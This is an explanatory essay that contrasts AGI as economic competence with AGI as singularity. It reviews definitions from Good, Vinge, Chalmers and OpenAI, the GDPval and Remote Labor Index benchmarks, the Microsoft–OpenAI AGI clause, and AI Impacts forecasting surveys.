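# AGI as economic competence and AGI as singularity: is human-level performance a meaningful milestone?

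## What do people mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly a person's breadth of ability. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could learn chess, draft a contract and work out why a boiler is noisy. Several of the largest AI companies have said they intend to build AGI, but they do not agree on what would count as AGI.

People use "AGI" for two different ideas. On the prosaic reading, AGI is a machine that matches or beats people across a set of economically valuable tasks, and its arrival is an event in the history of work. On the cosmic reading, it is the start of machine intelligence far beyond the human, which would be an event in the history of life on Earth. These labels are only descriptive, and people switch between the two ideas without noticing. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model Astra on September 3, 2026,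 it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that machines met some of the older definitions years ago and still lack faculties that other definitions require.

"Prosaic" also has a separate meaning in AI safety. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that people build by extending existing techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. The term describes only how people build AGI, so a prosaic AGI in Christiano's sense could still bring about the cosmic outcome.

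### The ultraintelligent machine and the singularity

The idea of AGI as singularity is older than the term AGI. The statistician Good (1965) claimed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about neural circuitry and meaning, but it is remembered for one short paragraph. There Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people could, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was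 wrong that someone would probably build one within the twentieth century, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Good's argument starts with a machine far above every human being, and his paragraph doesn't discuss a machine that is only as good as an ordinary person. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, splits the claim into steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, but the step from AI to AI+ needs a separate argument. Chalmers expects that step to take decades at most, partly because computer technology has always kept advancing, though he allows for what he calls defeaters: a disaster, a lack of motivation, or a deliberate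 effort to stop it. He also grants that the scheme assumes that people and machines can be ranked by intelligence, which critics might reject.

One can accept everything in Good's paragraph and still think that human-level performance is an unremarkable milestone. This also matters for AGI as economic competence, since a machine that does an average office worker's job is not the machine Good describes.

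Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning in a 1983 opinion article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. By analogy, a mind that ran such experiments much faster still would leave human history as far behind as humans left the other animals, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought such a mind could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their computers, or from biologists directly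 improving the human brain.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He traced the word back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", but judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. Vinge came close to anticipating the distinction between the two readings. He expected machines to take over higher and higher level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived. He saw this as a symptom of the approaching singularity, while somebody who holds the prosaic reading would see it as the most important development.

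The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea of the singularity to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. His version depends less on a single runaway machine than on exponential improvement in computing power and other technologies, with each advance speeding the next and people merging with what they build. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2030. Kurzweil put the singularity itself at 2045, so one of its best-known proponents did not treat it as the same moment as the arrival of human-level AI.

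All three writers borrowed, or have since had attached to them, a term with an exact meaning in mathematics. A quantity has a singularity in time if it becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth does not do this: something that doubles every two years is enormous after a century and still finite. To reach infinity the doublings themselves must speed up. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are human-equivalent machines running on those same computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is

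2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years the number of doublings has no limit.

Physics rules out a singularity in the strict sense of infinite growth, as Chalmers says, because finite energy can't sustain the pattern indefinitely. He therefore distinguishes two other senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the sense he considers core, it is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The physical objection applies only to the strict sense and leaves open whether machine ability could rise very far and very fast before reaching a physical limit. Human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near that limit.

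### A machine that can do the job

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about the next arms race. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. Such systems could learn facts about the world in general, draw conclusions from them, and work at almost any point in industry or war "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". He cared about whether they could replace human brains in running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

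Gubrud defined AGI this way because, he argued, people limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight more than materials or technology do. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. AGI would remove this limit by removing the need for people. The danger he had in mind was a fully automated military economy that obeys orders without delay, and this would require only the prosaic kind of AGI.

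But the cosmic reading appears a few lines later. Gubrud argued that a machine that reasoned as well as a person would also never need a break, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and would not need twenty years of education, since its owners could copy it. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He expected real systems to develop unevenly and to bypass human equivalence altogether, and he went on to discuss Vinge's singularity. The first definition of AGI on record therefore combines a prosaic test with partly cosmic expectations, so it is hard to blame later confusion about the term on marketing alone.

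Hardly anybody in AI noticed Gubrud's paper, and researchers later arrived at the name independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he thought too provocative. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name. He conceded that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody quite knows what "intelligence" means. But he preferred it to Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", which implied that everybody else's systems were weak. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy, where it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

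Goertzel's circle cared about machines that could handle many kinds of problem, including ones their makers had not foreseen. The economic measure came instead from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research at Stanford. His 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* proposed replacing Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an employment test. Machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress.

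Nilsson argued for building general systems that could learn a job much as a new employee does, rather than a separate machine for every occupation. The test alone cannot distinguish between these approaches, because a thousand narrow machines, each built for a different job, would score as well as one machine that had learned all the jobs. A high score therefore shows that work can be automated, but only suggests that a general system is responsible.

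OpenAI's 2018 charter then gave the prosaic reading its best-known wording by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in that the systems must outperform people rather than just do acceptable work, but looser in that "most" allows for a good deal of work they cannot do. The definition does not specify whether to measure work by hours, wages or number of tasks, and whether a system qualifies depends heavily on which tasks are included.

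In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare OpenAI's definition with wordings from Google and Microsoft. Google defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes a common view that AGI matches human performance at all tasks. These definitions differ widely in how many tasks they cover ("most" or "all") and which kind ("cognitive" or "economically valuable"). Fletcher and Khan add that none of them makes clear whether the machine has to match the best person at each task, an average person, or someone picked at random. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more demanding and more specific definition, under which AI can do the great bulk of non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months.

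Meanwhile, the meaning of AGI has become more ambitious. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, uses AGI and superintelligence as synonyms and describes two warring AGI systems throwing humanity back to the seventeenth century overnight. Agüera y Arcas himself treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT, were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. This seems a fair account of what "general" ought to mean, but it does not help much with the question of economic competence, because an employer has little use for a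 machine that can attempt everything but does nothing well.

### Definitions by ability and definitions by effect

Some definitions in this field describe what a machine can do, and others describe what happens to the world because of it. Superintelligence, or ASI, is defined by ability. AISafety.info, an educational site, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early form of the same idea. OpenAI's definition of AGI is also about ability, although it sounds economic, because a system that could outperform people at most paid work would satisfy it even if nobody put it to work.

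Transformative AI is the main term defined by its effect. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI's long-run consequences, defines it as AI with an impact at least as big as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI need not be general or resemble a person in any way. Karnofsky has argued that AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive consequences even if it fell short of AGI. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI rapidly increases machine ability by improving AI. It is one possible route from AGI to superintelligence.

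Businesspeople have proposed defining AGI by economic effects that are easier to measure. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has said that true AGI would mean economic growth of 10 per cent. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI in their partnership to $100 billion in profits. This threshold mattered legally because the agreement limited Microsoft's claim on whatever OpenAI built after reaching AGI. Fletcher and Khan worry that such a clause may reward the parties for delaying the declaration or keeping the definition vague. Profits also don't show whether a machine is general, since a company can earn $100 billion without such a machine, or lose money on one if competitors have one too.

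Some definitions are hard to classify as being about either ability or effect. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to speak of transformative AI, but he would detect it with an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes for a job if an employer, after seeing its work, would hire it without knowing that it was a machine. Transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money paid for them. This is Nilsson's test with a pass mark added, and it measures ability, so calling the result "transformative" assumes that the effect will follow.

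Much of the argument about AGI depends on that assumption, which can fail in two ways. Machines might be able to do most work and yet change the economy slowly, because firms, laws and habits take time to adjust, or because a few tasks that still need people slow down the rest. Or a system that is very bad at half of what an office worker does might be good enough at AI research to start a much larger change.

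Asking whether human-level performance is a meaningful milestone therefore means asking three questions. Is the economic threshold real, or is it a line somebody has drawn in the middle of gradual progress? Does much change when machines cross it? And does something far larger follow quickly, so that the crossing matters mainly as a warning? Answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and he and the other pioneers fully expected machines to go past it.

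## How is AGI measured as a basket of economic tasks?

Measuring "most economically valuable work" requires a task basket, a weighted list of tasks on which to compare machines with people. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort to allow. An economic definition must also address weights, reliability, cost, physical work and the date of the basket.

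Two benchmarks from 2025 make these choices very differently. OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) by starting with national statistics and narrowing them down to single tasks. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) by starting with finished work they bought from freelancers.

### Which tasks, and how much each one counts

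OpenAI built GDPval from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment. In another, a government service representative answers a question about a savings plan.

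The Remote Labor Index (RLI) has 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients on Upwork. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one public example, a professional spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features.

GDPval excludes manual labour, tasks that depend on talking to other people and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge. The RLI excludes physical work, tutoring and other work with clients, and anything that requires a team. GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, while all American wages come to more than $10 trillion, so a perfect score would not directly measure performance in the occupations that earn most of the country's pay. This matters for OpenAI's own definition of AGI, because the charter does not exclude jobs such as plumbing or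 nursing. METR's definition, by contrast, covers only non-physical work.

Then there are the weights. Suppose the basket has ten tasks and a machine beats people at seven of them, but those seven carry only 40 per cent of wages. By count the machine does 70 per cent of the work and passes the "most" test. By value it does 40 per cent and fails. In general the score is

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

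where x is 1 for a task the machine wins and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight. Setting every w to 1 gives the count, and setting it to the wages paid for the task gives the value.

In the RLI's first results, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but those projects made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Weighting projects by price also changed the ranking. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1 per cent against 1.7) but earned less from them ($858 against $1,180). With so few successes the reversal may be luck, but it shows how easily the two measures can disagree when prices are skewed, as they are in the RLI, where half the projects cost $200 or less and a few cost more than $10,000.

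GDPval mixes the two approaches. It selects occupations by wages but counts each task equally in the headline score. In the 220-task subset that OpenAI used for its published results, the median task is worth about $175 and the most valuable about $4,100.

Weighting by wages is also debatable. In *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to base a general test on shares of GDP or the official list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable systems pay off most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. Their basket covers those fields and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent on it. The basket is sensible for an investor, or for someone worried about a sudden jump in AI research, but it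 is a poor way to find out whether machines can do most people's jobs.

### Compared with whom, how reliably and at what cost

The average person knows no tax law, so a machine that knows some will beat them at it. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating randomly chosen humans is therefore not very interesting, since employers hire specialists. In line with this reasoning, GDPval and the RLI both compare each machine's output with a professional's.

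The result can depend on whether a model must outperform professionals or only match them. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting beat the professional on 50 per cent of GDPval tasks and tied on another 21 per cent. It therefore matched or beat professionals on 71 per cent of the tasks, but the rounded figure of 50 per cent doesn't show whether it outperformed them on most. The judging is also noisy, as human graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. When OpenAI showed a second set of experts the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 23 per cent of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

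Reliability is a separate problem, because jobs consist of steps. If a job has ten steps and a machine gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35 per cent of the time. To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99 per cent of the time. The independence assumption matters a lot here. A worker who notices and repairs mistakes does better than this arithmetic suggests, and one whose early misunderstanding spoils everything afterwards may have no chance of rescuing that job.

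Partial credit overstates how useful a model's work is, because an employer who receives two-thirds of a report still has to find out what is missing. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional workflows, the leading model has an overall score of 77.4 per cent but a pass rate of 45.9 per cent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, and the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. Hong (2026) tested newer models in a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

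That checking takes up much of the time a machine saves. On the GDPval subset, a professional takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a machine's attempt. GPT-5 produces its attempt about 90 times faster than the person, in roughly four and a half minutes. But suppose the professional reviews the attempt and redoes the task whenever the machine's version is not the better one. GPT-5 won 39 per cent of the time, so the expected time is

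4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The speed-up falls from ninetyfold to 1.12-fold. On these averages, a model saves no time until it wins about 27 per cent of tasks, when the work it saves the professional takes as long as the review. GPT-4o, an earlier model, won 12.5 per cent and would have made the professional slower.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that this calculation understates the model's economic value in one respect, because reviewers get quicker with practice and learn to write better instructions. It also overstates that value by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Employers have to account for review time and the risk of such failures, but a definition of AGI that mentions only the quality of the output, as OpenAI's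 does, leaves them out.

### The dating problem

Economic historians usually estimate that about three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800. Fewer than 2 per cent do now, and tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines outperform people at most of what the farmers of 1800 did. Measured against the work of that time, machines passed the "most economically valuable work" test generations ago, but nobody considers them AGI. The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition excludes a tractor with a driver. It would not exclude a fleet of driverless farm machines, which would still be nothing like a general intelligence.

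One response is to update the basket as the economy changes and ask whether machines do most of the work that is valuable at the time. But this test gets harder to pass as machines improve, because the work they take over becomes cheap and so counts for less in the basket. Suppose desk work makes up $60 of every $100 of output and manual work the other $40. Machines take over all the desk work, its price falls by 95 per cent, and people buy twice as much of it. Desk work is then worth $6. If manual work still brings in $40, machines account for 6/46 of the economy, or 13 per cent, compared with 60 per cent on the old basket. Someone who looked only at the updated basket would conclude that little had changed, even though machines had taken over all the desk work.

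The other response is to fix the basket at a stated date, as statistical offices do when they track the price of the same shopping list from year to year. Mazeika and colleagues use exactly this device in a measure they call autoflation. For each project in the RLI they take the cheaper of two prices, what the freelancer charged or what the cheapest successful AI cost, and then they work out how far the total bill has fallen:

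autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheaper prices) ÷ (sum of the human prices).

If no AI can do a project, it is counted at the human price. The result is easy to interpret, but a fixed basket becomes outdated. Over fifty years, ordinary software could automate the tasks on a 2025 list while people moved on to other work, much as they left farming, and it would never feel as if AGI had arrived.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest an answer to the dating problem. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the new jobs they retrained for. A system that could do all of today's remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have the same general skills that let people retrain, so it could take on new jobs as they appeared. This seems the best answer, and it is close to Nilsson's idea of a machine that learns a job as a new employee would.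 But it makes the basket only evidence of generality. A benchmark would then need to measure how quickly a system learns work outside the basket, and neither GDPval nor the RLI tests that directly.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

OpenAI had professionals in the relevant occupation compare unlabelled human and AI work, spending over an hour on each comparison. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human on 47.6 per cent of tasks. By February 2026 the top score was 74 per cent, by GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham. Stronger models have appeared since, so the record is probably higher now.

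For the RLI, three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the best score had risen from 2.5 per cent at launch to 15.8 per cent, by Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the figure as 16.1 per cent in July.

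| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, summer 2026 | – | 15.8% |

The contrast holds even for a single model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 per cent of GDPval tasks and completed 2.5 per cent of RLI projects, though at a lower effort setting.

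The greater length of RLI projects can't be the main explanation, though Brand and Burnham give it some weight. On GDPval, success falls as tasks get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken a person, models did no worse on the long ones and perhaps slightly better. Models still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

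The kind of work is a more likely explanation for the gap between GDPval and RLI results. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models are best at. RLI projects mostly produce visual or audio work, and a model that can't properly inspect its own animation can't detect its flaws. Early agents submitted eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and 3D views of a house that looked different in each image. More recently, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator with a crude 3D model that did not match it.

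Part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent on RLI reflects better test conditions. In the first runs, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. They now get up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises the work before they submit it. These changes can't explain the whole rise, since Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 per cent after the first round of improvements. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ by a factor of two under much the same conditions, although Fable 5 had a spending cap of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The headline rate doesn't account for this spending, and the $150 cap is not far below the $200 that the median project cost when a person did it.

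The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The automated judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human judges. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but badly overstated their abilities. The Center's explanation is that judging such work requires the same skill with professional software that the models lack.

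Neither percentage measures the share of work that AI can take over. GDPval tasks come with all their context, whereas much of office work is finding out what the task is. When OpenAI cut the task instructions to about 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. RLI briefs are also complete, though that is more realistic for freelance work. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on both tests would mean people delegating and checking more of their work, with whole professions still not automated. That seems right for these two tests as they stand. But the tests sample different parts of the economy, so the low RLI score is no reason to dismiss GDPval as hype. A bookkeeper, for example, can learn more from GDPval than from RLI, which includes a lot of animation work.

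### Measuring skill levels and mental abilities

Some researchers define the human level without choosing a basket of jobs. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats AGI as a position on a grid. One axis is generality, from narrow to general. The other is performance, in five levels:

- **Emerging:** about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
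- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

The scheme compares AI with skilled adults, which is a far more precise human benchmark than the one in OpenAI's charter. The paper classed ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they could attempt almost anything but fell below the median skilled person at most of it. The scheme is vaguer about tasks. It covers a wide range of non-physical ones, including "metacognitive" tasks such as learning new skills, but does not give a complete list. Todd says the required range is ultimately arbitrary. An advantage of using levels is that nobody has to pick a single moment when AGI arrives, and a lawyer or regulator could attach different consequences to different levels.

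*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. It adapts its tests from those that psychologists give to people, and each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

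GPT-5's scores vary widely across the abilities that make up the total. It earned the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, and none for storing new long-term memories. A worker with that memory score could perform very well each day but would remember nothing from the day before. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the list of abilities also omits six physical or sensory domains found in one standard version of the theory, including touch, smell and bodily movement.

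Simple averaging lets a strength in one ability make up for a gap in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that people with an extreme deficit in one core ability usually have trouble functioning, and it compares different ways of averaging. The standard family of averages, for n abilities with scores s between 0 and 1, is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. At p = ½ the same ten scores give about 49 per cent, and as p approaches zero so does the result, because GPT-5 scores zero on memory. There is no neutral value of p. The right choice depends on whether a system can work around a gap, as it partly can for memory by keeping notes. For a single task in a job, a low p is often more accurate, because skill at arithmetic doesn't make up for a surgeon's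 assistant being unable to see.

A machine can also do well on the ability scores and badly on the job tests, or the reverse. No single well-educated adult can do most jobs in an economy that needs radiologists, patent lawyers and sound engineers. Similarly, a machine could score 100 per cent on the ten abilities and still lack the training for any of these jobs, although it should be able to learn them. A machine with no long-term memory, meanwhile, could do many short tasks profitably. Mazeika and colleagues still find the list of abilities useful for explaining failures, and trace many failed RLI projects to weak visual and auditory checking.

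Aguilera Briones shows that the same evidence can lead to different verdicts on whether a system is AGI, depending on the definition. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the DeepMind levels or the psychological definition. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that machines were actually replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a finding.

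### AGI as a contract term

This problem affected Microsoft and OpenAI because a clause limited Microsoft's claim on anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. According to OpenAI's public description of its structure, its board would decide when that had happened, using the charter's definition. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights to future technology by deciding that it had met a vague definition, with no task basket, reference worker or pass mark to check the decision against.

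The $100 billion profit test, which METR traces to a December 2024 TechCrunch report, was apparently an attempt to make the sentence less vague. Profit is poor evidence of generality, but if the test is treated as a basket of tasks, customers set the weights, and profit also reflects reliability and running costs.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a revised agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI, no longer had the final decision, and Microsoft's rights depended much less on whether AGI had been reached. The companies did not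 say in the announcement what test the panel would apply.

The blogger natlikethat reports in *Why there is no AGI* that the companies rewrote the deal again on April 27, 2026, removing the AGI clause and relying on a fixed date in 2032. The post presents this as the end of the board's unilateral power, though the 2025 revision had already curbed that power. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super-useful term", and concludes that the threshold moment was never coming.

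The contract's history doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A contract needs a trigger that both sides can recognise and neither can manipulate, and many real changes don't provide one. For example, nobody could have written a workable clause that took effect at the start of the industrial revolution.

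## How have forecasters worded the human-level threshold?

Like Microsoft's and OpenAI's lawyers, forecasters have to decide what would count as AGI before they can put a date on it, and they have chosen very different thresholds. In forecasts from the past three years, the year by which AGI or something like it has a 50% chance of arriving ranges from 2028 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a surprising amount comes from the wording of the question.

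### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about the full automation of labour, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, without human help. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the forecasts don't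 cover when employers would start using the machines.

Respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation a 50 per cent chance by 2116. This is the wrong way round. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task they should be able to do every occupation. If H is the year of HLMI and F is the year of full automation, F can't be later than H, and for any year t

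P(F ≤ t) ≥ P(H ≤ t).

Full automation should therefore have been forecast for the same date as HLMI or an earlier one. The need for somebody to combine a job's separate tasks and set priorities doesn't explain the later date, because that is also a task, and the HLMI question covers every task. The combined forecasts also put the full automation of surgery and of AI research later than HLMI, which is just as inconsistent.

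Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also answered the question on full automation after forecasting when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

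The effect of the assumption about disruption seems too small to explain 69 years, unless respondents thought a collapse of science was very likely. The earlier questions are a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about surgeons has a hard case in mind, whereas "every task" doesn't bring any particular hard task to mind. The jobs that respondents most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, so many of them were thinking of work much like their own.

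The gap is also much smaller at the early end, where respondents gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and full automation a 10 per cent chance by 2037. Most of the difference comes from how long the combined forecast allows for slow progress. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50 per cent, which may not be the typical respondent's own 50 per cent date. AI Impacts included answers of "never" in the average as dates 100 million years away.

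Every round has shown a gap between HLMI and full automation. In the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation 122 years away, or 77 years after HLMI. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the forecasts have moved earlier, to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, a gap of 56 years.

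AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the 2042 forecast, the most recent in the series, predates GPT-5 and the later models that have led the job benchmarks. About 10 per cent of the people it invited replied, and the results include 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

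The layout of a question also affects the forecast. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. It gave the other half fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and asked how likely HLMI was by then. Respondents who named the years put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and those given fixed dates put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which Grace and colleagues present as a main finding. The drop is still informative because both surveys used the same mixture of layouts, but the effect of layout is too large to treat the combined forecast of 2047 as accurate to within a decade.

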